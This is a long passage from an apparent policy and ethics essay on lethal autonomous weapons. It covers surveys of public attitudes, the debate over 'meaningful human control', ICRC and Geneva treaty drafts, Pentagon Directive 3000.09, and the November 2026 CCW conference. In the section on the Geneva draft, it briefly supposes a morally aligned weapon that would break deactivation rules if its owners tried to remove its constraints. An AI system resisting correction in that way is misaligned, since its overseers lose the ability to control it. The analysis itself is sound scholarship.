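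In two large American surveys, moral conviction about autonomous weapons was common, but people opposed the weapons for different reasons. Some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Someone whose moral view depends on outcomes could oppose these weapons today and call for them in ten years, without changing any moral belief, if the weapons came to protect civilians better.

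To find out how many people hold the absolute view, researchers would have to keep improving the machine until each person accepts it or refuses for good. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered such a trial in May. They planned to offer about 1,500 Americans a choice between human decision-makers and an AI system. For half of the participants the system would control weapons, and for the other half it would replace judges. The system starts out no better than the humans, then becomes 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent better, and up to 100 per cent better for those who still refuse. The researchers call people who reject every offer "never-switchers". They would ask separately about military success, civilian protection and cost, so they could distinguish people who reject an AI that would save money from people who reject one that would save lives.

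Participants in the weapons groups would also decide how much of the researchers' money goes to Stop Killer Robots, and they would lose part of a small bonus if they changed the amount. This should help show who holds the view strongly enough to pay for it. The registration contains no results. Even someone who never switches might only distrust the numbers, or might have a threshold that none of the offers reached. But a large group who refused every improvement in civilian protection would be much better evidence of an absolute objection than anything in the earlier surveys.

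### The public conscience

Public opinion might help to show that killing by machine is illegal, but it cannot show that it is wrong, since majorities have approved of terrible things. Under the Martens clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague peace conference, people in war whom no treaty covers are still protected by "the dictates of public conscience", among other principles. Human Rights Watch appealed to the clause in *Losing Humanity*. Lawyers disagree about whether it can outlaw a weapon by itself or only helps them to interpret other rules.

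The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the appeal with a survey in 2013 and found that about 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. When she asked people to explain their answers in their own words, opponents tended to mention moral principles, while most supporters wanted to protect their own forces. Horowitz then asked a version of her question without further information, and 48 per cent opposed the weapons while 38 per cent supported them. But support rose to 61 per cent when he described them as protecting American troops and as more effective than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

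Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that he had led people to his answer by giving them only reasons in favour, without asking what they would think if the weapons ran out of control or killed civilians. Her main argument was that a conscience is supposed to restrain people when doing wrong would be useful. If some people approve of torture once a pollster assures them that it would stop a bomb, we learn what would tempt them, not whether they think torture is right.

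Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested how firm the opposition was, and he left out the drawbacks because Carpenter had already shown that people were hostile without hearing them. Most people know little about these weapons, so their first answer may not be a settled opinion, and politicians will give them reasons before any real decision. A question about autonomous weapons also mixes views on autonomy with views on weapons, since a pacifist will oppose an armed drone whether or not it is autonomous. Carpenter answered in a comment that Horowitz had asked people to switch off their consciences long enough to fill in his survey.

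Carpenter is right about the safety of one's own troops, which is mostly a reason of self-interest. A 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 Americans shows how strong such reasons can be. Only 39 per cent supported developing autonomous weapons, but 53 per cent did if other countries built them first. However, Carpenter counts sparing foreign civilians as a moral argument when supporters of the weapons make it, so her criticism of Horowitz does not apply to the experiment about Boko Haram. Both drones in that experiment kept the troops safe, so the people who changed their minds were not protecting their own side. They seem to have been weighing one moral reason against another, as people guided by conscience should.

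This also makes it harder to interpret the reasons people give in ordinary polls. In an Ipsos survey for Human Rights Watch, about 61 per cent of people across many countries opposed the weapons. Of those opponents, 66 per cent said that letting machines kill would "cross a moral line", and only 42 per cent mentioned technical failures. Yet in the experiments better technology changed many minds, which we would not expect if we took these answers at face value. At least some people who cite a moral line must be willing to drop that objection if the technology is good enough.

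However, opposition does not always collapse when people hear the other side. A University of Maryland survey gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning the weapons. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against a ban convincing, including the one about fewer civilian casualties, but between 74 and 81 per cent said the same of the arguments for one. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an American advocacy group commissioned in March, 57 per cent said that AI weapons should never decide on their own to take a life, and 29 per cent disagreed. Neither survey asked people to suppose that the weapons make fewer mistakes, so the results show that the public would back a ban on the weapons it expects to get.

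The evidence therefore gives Human Rights Watch some support for using the Martens clause against weapons that make more mistakes than soldiers do, but much less for using it against a weapon that would have spared the 12 civilians. The evidence also comes from a narrow part of the public. The experiments with drones recruited people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Germany and China, and Jungherr and colleagues left out countries at war, such as Ukraine. A villager in northern Nigeria might care only about the number of mistakes, or might find it unbearable that foreigners had sent a machine to decide which of her neighbours to kill.

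## Whether meaningful human control is more than technical control

Campaigners ask governments to keep weapons under "meaningful human control", which an engineer might take as a request for better engineering. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025), an article from a Canadian peace research institute, observes that AI researchers talk about alignment while diplomats talk about accountability and humanitarian law, and that the two groups rarely use each other's terms. Whether a perfectly aligned weapon would satisfy the campaigners depends on whether they and the engineers want the same thing.

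Technical control means that a system does what its operators want, and that they can predict what it will do and stop it. An intent-aligned weapon by definition does what its commander wants, including stopping when he wants it to. But he may be able to predict its behavior only in general terms, as a taxi passenger can predict that she will reach the station even if she doesn't know which streets the driver will use. The commander can predict that the weapon will attack only targets he would want it to attack, but he may have no idea who they will be. Much of the argument about meaningful human control is over whether this kind of prediction is enough.

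Law-aligned and morally aligned weapons refuse some orders, so they give their operators less technical control than an intent-aligned weapon does. The intent-aligned weapon is therefore the best test of whether technical control is enough for meaningful human control.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013, in a paper on British policy. A minister had just told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports back to a person, and said that letting it fire without asking would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles. Article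 36 replied that human control must mean more than setting some limits on a weapon's mission, because somebody always does that and the minister's promise would otherwise have ruled out nothing.

The paper set three conditions. The people responsible for an attack must have adequate information about the area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aim of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The conditions apply to each individual attack, though one attack may have several targets.

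That November, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) said that a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not have meaningful control. It also discussed an existing kind of artillery shell that searches an area for something like the heat of a tank's engine and homes in on the first match. The commander positions the search area shortly before firing but does not choose the vehicle, and the shell could home in on a tractor or a school bus. To control such a shell, the commander has to know what its sensor might mistake for a tank, and keep the area small enough and the time short enough to know what is there.

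Human Rights Watch (2013) used the phrase at the same Geneva meeting, but apparently meant something stricter. It told delegates that it would be "inherently wrong" for robotic weapons to make life-and-death decisions, and that there should always be meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions". It seemed to want a person to make every decision to kill, whereas a commander who fired the shell into a small area he knew well might meet Article 36's conditions even though the shell picked the vehicle.

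Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 worked the idea out more fully. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and someone who presses a button because a computer says so, without understanding why, is not really in control. They set four conditions:

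- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome they want, how the technology works and where they will use it.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and it is possible to intervene in time.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

Only the condition about technology concerns the machine alone, and perfect alignment does not fully meet even that one. Alignment makes a weapon reliable, and predictable in the taxi passenger's sense, but it does not make the weapon transparent, since a commander can trust a weapon without understanding why it acts as it does. Roff and Moyes treat alignment as one part of human control. If a user's goal changes, the system has to be aligned with the new goal, and the user needs some assurance that this has happened. But they say the technology's features alone cannot secure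 human control.

If a commander needs information about the place of an attack only to prevent mistakes, he won't need it when the weapon never makes any, because the weapon will have better information than he does. Article 36 (2016) offered a different reason for him to have it, which it said did not depend on what machines can do. The law of war is addressed to people. A machine that fires at the heat pattern of a tank is carrying out a process that a commander has judged to be lawful, not applying the law itself. As Article 36 reads the law, a person has to make that judgment for each attack and needs the information to make it.

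Article 36 feared that as weapons became able to search wider areas for longer, governments would stretch the meaning of "an attack" until a single legal judgment covered a large operation. An officer who approved a week of strikes across a province as one attack might accept the total harm even though some individual strikes were unlawful. A law-aligned weapon would remove that danger by refusing the unlawful strikes, but no person would have judged the lawful ones individually. Article 36 admits that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a narrow limit on what counts as one attack. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, goes further, arguing that the law requires weapons to comply with its rules but does not explicitly require human control.

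### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential philosophical account of meaningful human control. It borrows a theory on which people are responsible for their actions only if whatever leads them to act responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, because the fear does not respond to reasons. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the means by which people act, so they apply both requirements to the people and the weapon together.

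One of their requirements, which they call tracking, is that a system must respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. A good record does not prove that it does. They describe software that seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A weapon that has only hit enemy lorries might similarly be responding to the dirt roads they drive on. To track the right reasons, it must also respond correctly when the facts are different, for instance when there are children in the lorry.

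The other requirement is tracing. At least one person who helps to design or use the system must be in a position to understand both its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we can trace the crash back to the decision to drink. Suppose that a drone's programmers know that it confuses tractors with tanks, but they assume that commanders will deal with the problem. The commanders accept responsibility for the drone but overestimate what it can do. In this case nobody meets the tracing requirement, even though they all mean no harm.

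Roughly speaking, perfect alignment meets the tracking condition but does not settle whether the tracing condition is met. A perfectly aligned weapon would not make the husky mistake, because it follows its standard whatever the facts turn out to be. But whether it tracks the *relevant* reasons depends on whose reasons those are. An intent-aligned weapon that shoots surrendering fighters responds perfectly to its commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. In their view, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot follow the law to carry out an unlawful attack controls it and is guilty. But they leave room for disagreement about whose reasons count, so someone who thinks the lawmakers' reasons should count could say that the intent-aligned weapon fails to track the relevant reasons.

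The morally aligned weapon has a different problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a weapon to track *human* reasons, but this one killed the young man at the well for reasons that no person had at the time. They could reply that the commander's wish to protect the village was reason enough. But the more a weapon's moral judgment surpasses its commander's, the less plausible it is that the weapon is tracking his reasons. Tracking must also be verifiable, and a weapon could be perfectly aligned without anyone being able to prove it.

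Alignment makes part of the tracing condition easier to meet, since the commander of a perfect weapon has no faults to learn about and only needs to know what the weapon is aligned with. But it can't make him regard the deaths as his own doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the concern that people who rely on computers for decisions feel less responsible for the results. They suggest training, experience and better institutions as remedies.

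Their conditions are less strict than Article 36's, because the commander only has to be *in a position* to understand the weapon and his role. They do not think a person must always decide shortly before each attack. A well-trained commander with a perfect weapon could therefore have meaningful human control over deaths he never thought about.

### Three jobs for a person

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for humans from the main objections to autonomous weapons. A person should catch failures before they cause violations of the law of war, and there should be someone to hold accountable. Decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property should also be made by a moral agent rather than a machine.

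A law-aligned weapon doesn't need a human to catch its failures, because it has none. An operator with a veto could still cancel attacks, but every attack they cancelled would have been lawful. An intent-aligned weapon wouldn't malfunction either, but it would still need a safeguard against its commander. A second officer whose agreement the weapon required would be better placed than the commander to provide it.

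Someone still has to be accountable for what the weapon does, whatever it is aligned with. The commander of an intent-aligned weapon can be accountable without approving each shot, so accountability requires a commander but not an operator at a screen. A person is also still needed to exercise moral agency, unless the weapon is itself a moral agent. This second requirement depends on the objections about dignity and about killing for the right reasons, so anyone who rejects those objections will think that no person is needed for this purpose.

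Amoroso and Tamburrini also distinguish five levels of control. At the first and highest, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a person chooses from a program's suggestions. At the third, a person approves a target that the program has selected, and at the fourth, a person can only veto an attack that the program is already carrying out. At the fifth, nobody is involved after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini would never permit the fifth level, and would require one of the first two unless governments agreed on an exception, which would depend on what a weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, a veto might be enough for guns that defend a manned base.

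They would demand more control over weapons that learn, hunt in swarms or circle for a long time looking for targets, because these features make a weapon less predictable. A perfect weapon could have all these features and still follow its standard just as faithfully. If it was aligned with the law, and its commander answered for its use, the case against the lowest level of control would rest almost entirely on moral agency.

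### Four cases

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, insists that control has to be more than "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch". Suppose a major launches an intent-aligned drone over a valley and orders it to attack enemy vehicles for a week. He doesn't know who lives in the valley. The off switch on his desk works, but he spends the week on paperwork and never looks at the screen. The drone destroys eleven lorries, all of which he would have wanted destroyed. The major has complete technical control, but he hasn't considered any of the targets.

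Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, describes systems that propose a target within seconds, which the operator can accept with a mouse click. Suppose an operator uses an ordinary, imperfect program of this kind and has ten seconds to decide whether each of sixty people dies, or ten minutes in all. She acts every time and can stop any strike, but she can't tell which proposals are wrong. She is not much better off than the person with the light and the fire button. Schwarz argues that such systems leave the operator less room to act as a moral agent, even though a human is still part of the process. If the program were perfect, every strike would be correct, but the operator would be no better at judging the targets.

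A sergeant with an old mortar has watched an enemy gun position for two days. His shells may land 100 metres from where he aims, and he cannot steer them or call them back, so he has little technical control. But he knows the target, knows that the surrounding fields are empty, and will have to answer for his decision to fire. Roff and Moyes want reliable technology, and this mortar is not reliable. They also say that predictability depends on where somebody uses a weapon, and the sergeant can predict that no stray shell will hit a civilian, which matters most here.

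The crew of a warship switch their anti-missile gun to automatic when several missiles approach. The gun fires faster than anyone could choose targets, and although the crew can override it, they may not have time. Like the major, they don't judge the individual targets, yet hardly anybody objects. As Article 36 noted in April 2013, people defend such weapons because the operators understand the sensors and control when and where they work. The crew use the gun for a few minutes, at sea, during an attack, so their one decision covers nearly everything the gun is likely to hit.

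| | Technical control | Article 36's conditions | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major with an aligned drone | Complete | Not met | Met, if he understands the drone and his own responsibility |
| Operator with ten seconds per target | Partial | Not met | Doubtful |
| Sergeant with an old mortar | Weak | Largely met | Met |
| Crew with an anti-missile gun | Strong | Arguably met | Met |

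So a person can have technical control without meaningful human control, as the major does on Article 36's account, or meaningful human control with very little technical control, as the sergeant does. The example of the gun also suggests that control does not require a separate decision about every target, only that a person's judgment covers what the weapon will do.

Another possible reason the gun bothers so few people is that missiles have nobody inside them. If it were just as reliable against piloted aircraft, the gun's crew would have the same knowledge and control, but many people would be less comfortable with the automatic mode. Their worry would then be about who dies, not about control. Article 36 now separates these issues by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a requirement of meaningful control over the rest. This seems clearer than using the word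 "meaningful" to cover both.

### Critics of the phrase

Arthur Holland Michel, who writes about military technology, thinks the word "meaningful" has held back more than a dozen years of negotiations. To some people it means that a person must keep a hand on the trigger. Others would count the work of an engineer who wrote part of the targeting software long before the battle. Article 36 answered this sort of complaint in 2016 by arguing that any other adjective, such as "appropriate" or "sufficient", would be just as vague until governments defined it, and that the phrase was meant to get them to do so. That was a fair reply at the time, but it gets weaker every year they fail to agree.

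Holland Michel would prefer "mindful" control, in which the user is attentive, undistracted and aware of their own biases. The weapon's screen might require the user to check another source for civilians before approving an attack, and after a disaster, investigators could ask whether the user had trusted the machine blindly. The major would plainly fail this test. The operator would fail it too unless her superiors gave her more time, and then the army would lose some of the speed it wanted from the program. Attention is hard to verify from outside, so "mindful" may not be a much easier standard to regulate by than "meaningful". But the proposal shows that the demand for human control is partly about the user's state of mind, which no improvement to the weapon can supply.

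"Meaningful human control" is vague partly because people want different things from it. A general may support it to reduce accidents, and a campaigner to protect human dignity. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, identifies five common purposes and argues that people need to say which one they mean before designing institutions to achieve it.

If the purpose of human control is safety, a human being may get in the way. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, points to systems that defend ships at speeds no person can match. She also argues that control is sometimes an illusion. In her example, a program recognises targets better than people do, but its testers wrongly distrust it whenever a real target is next to something that looks like a school bus. The designers remove the misleading information from the screen, and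 the testers then correctly agree with the program more often. This makes the system safer, but it is hard to say how much control people have when the designers have changed what they see to get them to agree.

She is also unconvinced that picking out one person differs morally from drawing a box on a map and describing whom to attack inside it, if the information is equally good. Her view is persuasive when the description leaves nothing to judge, as "soldiers in enemy uniform carrying rocket launchers towards our base" nearly does, because a perfect weapon would apply the description at least as well as a person. It is less persuasive when someone must still decide, for example, how many bystanders' deaths to accept, because the person drawing the box does not yet know who will be there.

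Missy Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), her article in Technology and Society, gives two examples of mistakes people have made while in control. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners mistook it for a warehouse about 500 yards away. In 1994 American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two of their own army's helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind that accident.

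Under Cummings's proposal, people would certify that a target is legitimate, and the weapon's makers and the military would have to prove that the weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks we would be obliged to use autonomous weapons if they ever passed that test. Certification is a good way to make weapons safer and might also provide the proof that tracking requires. But people were not in meaningful control of the Belgrade bombing as Article 36 defines it. The planners had time and authority, but they failed the information condition because they were wrong about what the building was. Cummings's proposal also keeps a person who judges whether each target is legitimate, which the major did not do.

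Trabucco objects that the debate concentrates on the last few seconds before a strike. She imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and gives its operator fifteen seconds to approve a strike before the vehicle enters a residential area. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. People then argue about whether the operator had meaningful control. Trabucco would also ask about the developers, who built a drone that could fire before the operator answered, and about the planner who authorised its use there. In her view, people exercise control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design through planning to the attack.

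This is sensible, though Roff and Moyes had already called for control before, during and after the fighting. Trabucco is less convincing when she sets accountability aside on the grounds that it does not affect how the system performs. Accountability can affect how carefully people build the system and whether they launch it. Her approach could also leave the developer, the planner and the operator each with a little control, but none with enough understanding to prevent a disaster. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven guard against this by requiring at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

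### Why somebody wants control

People who want human control to prevent accidental or unlawful deaths are asking for technical control, with the law as the standard. A law-aligned weapon would give them what they want, and a human operator might contribute nothing but mistakes.

The answer is different for people who mainly want to avoid responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) takes to be the purpose of the phrase "meaningful human control". Besides technical control, they need a person who understands the weapon and knows that they will have to answer for what it does. But an army could provide this through training and discipline, and an intent-aligned weapon would make it easier, since nobody could blame the machine for doing something its commander did not want.

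Article 36 wants a person to judge each attack, which even a perfectly aligned AI cannot provide. The demand is reasonable if it matters that a person makes the judgment, and not only that the judgment is correct. It doesn't require a person to choose every target, as the anti-missile gun shows, but it limits the area and length of time a single order may cover.

Human Rights Watch's version is stricter still. If only a person may decide to kill, and a weapon that selects its own target has made that decision, then an autonomous weapon that kills people can never be under meaningful human control. Requiring meaningful human control in this sense would ban such weapons. The requirement adds no new argument to the ones about dignity and moral reasons, and it fails if those arguments fail.

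None of these versions restricts which human should be in control. A tyrant who studied every file and personally ordered each killing would have full meaningful human control. Preventing that requires limits on who may command the weapons, which is a separate demand.

The major, by contrast, could meet Article 36's conditions without modifying his drone. He could restrict it to one road for one night, find out who uses the road, decide how many bystanders' deaths he would accept, and stay at the screen in case something changed. The drone would be no more accurate and would probably destroy fewer lorries.

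## What treaty drafts and military policies ask for

No treaty yet limits how long a commander may leave an autonomous weapon searching for targets. But humanitarian organisations, diplomats and the Pentagon have all written or proposed rules, most of which mention human control or human judgment. We can find out how much these rules require beyond good engineering by asking whether a perfectly aligned weapon would comply with each one.

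### What the Red Cross would ban

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the targets, area and duration of use, and requiring supervision by a person who could step in.

A perfect weapon could comply with the ban on unpredictable weapons, because its commander could count on it to follow its standard. How much else he must be able to predict depends on what he has to control. In September 2026, an ICRC representative told diplomats in Geneva that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). A commander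 who sends a perfect weapon after tanks in an empty desert for one night has that control. The major who left his drone over a valley for a week may not have had it, because he knew so little about who lived there.

The proposed ban on targeting people makes no exception for autonomous weapons, however well they select targets. Under the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents a person. Part of this wording comes from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ban would have protected the second fighter on the mountain track, but not the tank crew, because the weapon's target profile represents the tank.

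In 2021 the ICRC gave ethical as well as legal reasons for this ban. In 2026 it still mentioned ethical concerns, but nearly all its arguments were about risk. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces would use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that criminals and terrorists would get hold of them. A weapon perfectly aligned with the law would spare the wounded, and it could follow human rights law too if its standard included that law. The fear of misuse would remain, since an intent-aligned weapon would also carry out the intentions of a criminal who controlled it.

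A rule can forbid a perfect weapon even if the reasons for the rule are mostly contingent. The ICRC is consistent, because it wants a law for the weapons that armies can build, and inspectors would find a flat ban easier to check than a rule that allowed only very good machines. But we can't tell from a ban's wording whether its supporters object in principle.

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. That excludes a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed, because they may have returned it by the time the weapon strikes. A perfect weapon would detect whether they had, but the rule would forbid it to attack the bus even with the soldiers still on board. The rule would not protect the children in Horowitz's Harpy example, because a military radar is military by nature even on the roof of a school.

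Stop Killer Robots similarly demands a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and meaningful human control over the use of force. According to another United Nations transcript, its representative told the September meeting that such control has two core components. Users must understand well enough how a system works, and they must sufficiently limit its operation and effects. Perfect alignment guarantees neither, since a commander can still misunderstand the weapon or deploy it with hardly any limits.

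The representative defended the ban on targeting people as part of the answer to racism, sexism and other discrimination that algorithms reproduce. That reason would not apply to a morally aligned weapon, because it would not discriminate in this way. The coalition's objection to "digital dehumanisation" would still apply, because even an unbiased machine has to turn people into data before it can target them.

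### The Geneva draft

The diplomats in Geneva were working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Governments extend it by adding a protocol for each type of weapon, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts (GGE) drafted "elements" of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

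The December 2025 version of the chair's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. It also asks for a human to assess the legal obligations, and for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A perfectly law-aligned weapon would need no human help if legal compliance were the only requirement, but it would satisfy the draft only if its commander did these things.

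The draft also includes something like a corrigibility requirement. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and either people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should be able to disable itself. An intent-aligned weapon would comply with these rules, but a morally aligned one might break them if its owners wanted to remove its moral constraints.

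Apart from restating the Martens clause, the December draft mentions ethics once, where it requires the people in charge of a weapon to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". It never uses the word "dignity". The requirement is weak, since a commander could meet it by thinking briefly about ethics and then launching the weapon anyway. Still, it would have required someone to consider more than the law, for example whether to kill the boy on the hillside. A law-aligned weapon would leave that thinking to its commander.

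On 1 September, Human Rights Watch asked governments to keep the ethical considerations in the text, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The report that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted at the end of that week left them out, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report in general, but does not identify who wanted the ethical considerations removed.

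During the debate, Panama's representative warned against crossing "a dangerous moral red line". This came close to an argument of principle, but most of her reasons were legal. She said that distinction and proportionality require a great deal of human reasoning, and that after a war crime somebody has to establish who was responsible.

Much of that week's argument was about word order. "Human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer clearly applied to "control". Israel had objected that the old order suggested a person supervising the weapon throughout an operation. In its view, people can also exercise judgment when they design the system, set its limits or decide to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that may be necessary. A software boundary that a drone cannot cross would presumably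 be another. Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" to apply to both words.

Singapore's representative thought that constant human control would contradict the idea of autonomy, and gave the example of air defence, where people have only seconds to react. The warship's gun is such a case, and the objection is fair. Bangladesh's representative worried about the opposite danger, that human involvement would become "merely remote or procedural". The major is a good example, because under the wording the group adopted, he could claim to have complied if he judged the drone's likely effects before he launched it. According to the United Nations, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control.

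The group also dropped the August draft's requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Pakistan's representative had explained that people can judge an attack beforehand only if they can predict what the weapon will do, and that their judgment is useful only if the weapon then does it consistently. The representative also said that nobody can investigate an attack or hold anyone to account afterwards without being able to trace and explain what happened. A flawless weapon whose reasoning nobody could reconstruct would have failed the August draft on this point, but it would not fail the final report.

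Russia's representative said that the meaning of these terms was unclear and offered to work on defining them. The American representative objected to a separate ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, saying that existing prohibitions already covered them. She also wanted to change "by" to "by means of" in a sentence about attacks on civilians by autonomous weapons, arguing that weapons are not persons and do not choose an object of attack. Her wording fits the view of Baker and Heller, who regard the weapon as an instrument, so it suits an intent-aligned weapon better than a morally aligned one.

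### The Pentagon's standard

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and American officials have explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva group, they distinguished human judgment over the use of force from human control over the weapon. They wrote that the key issue was ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

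That is close to a definition of intent alignment, so a perfectly intent-aligned weapon would provide much of what the directive is meant to achieve. The major would comply with the directive if his superiors thought one decision a week was an appropriate level of judgment.

The directive treats people differently from objects only in its procedures. Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt, but only if they fire at objects such as missiles.

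Human Rights Watch wrote in March 2026 that the department's January memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment. The word "apparently" matters because a strategy memo does not ordinarily cancel a directive, which stays in force until the department withdraws or replaces it. The requirement may therefore remain in force while officials who want to adopt AI quickly give it less weight. Either way, it is a policy and not a law, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. A company that has agreed to "any lawful use" of its AI would have no ground to object to such a change.

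### The Holy See

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church and a party to the CCW, has made the clearest official objection in principle. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI, repeated the sentence in January 2025, on the grounds that machines lack the uniquely human capacity for moral judgment.

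Francis had already written that nobody can reduce the capacity for moral judgment to a program, because even an intelligent machine remains a machine. On that view, a flawless record would not show that a weapon had moral judgment, so the objection applies even to a morally aligned weapon, and a better machine could not prove it wrong.

His successor, Leo XIV, used his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026 to accuse political and military leaders of increasingly avoiding responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines. He called this a betrayal of the humanist principles that protect every civilisation. An intent-aligned weapon would make it harder for leaders to avoid responsibility, but they would still be delegating the choice of whom to kill.

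The following table applies four of these standards to a law-aligned weapon, and shows whether it may carry out each order.

| Order | Red Cross proposals | September 2026 report | Directive 3000.09 | Holy See |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack enemy tanks in an empty desert for one night | Yes | Yes | Yes, after senior review | No, if choosing a tank means choosing to kill its crew |
| Attack any fighter on a mountain track for one night | No | Yes | Yes, after senior review | No |
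| Attack enemy vehicles in an inhabited valley for a week | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, after senior review and if superiors think one decision is enough | No, on the same condition as for tanks |

### The November conference

The parties to the CCW met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol within a year. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. By the middle of the week 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

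Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so the talks continued informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for an advocacy group, describes how the wording changed during the final night. Supporters of a treaty first stopped insisting on a protocol. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

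The conference adopted a mandate for the experts to write an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature", a phrase from their previous mandate. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the experts will consider how existing law applies to the weapons, what would help governments follow it, and whether the law needs to be clearer or go further. They will meet for ten days a year, and their 2028 report is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

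This is some progress, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, not the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC considered it a missed opportunity. The experts' recommendation will also need consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol again in 2028.

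### What governments still disagree about

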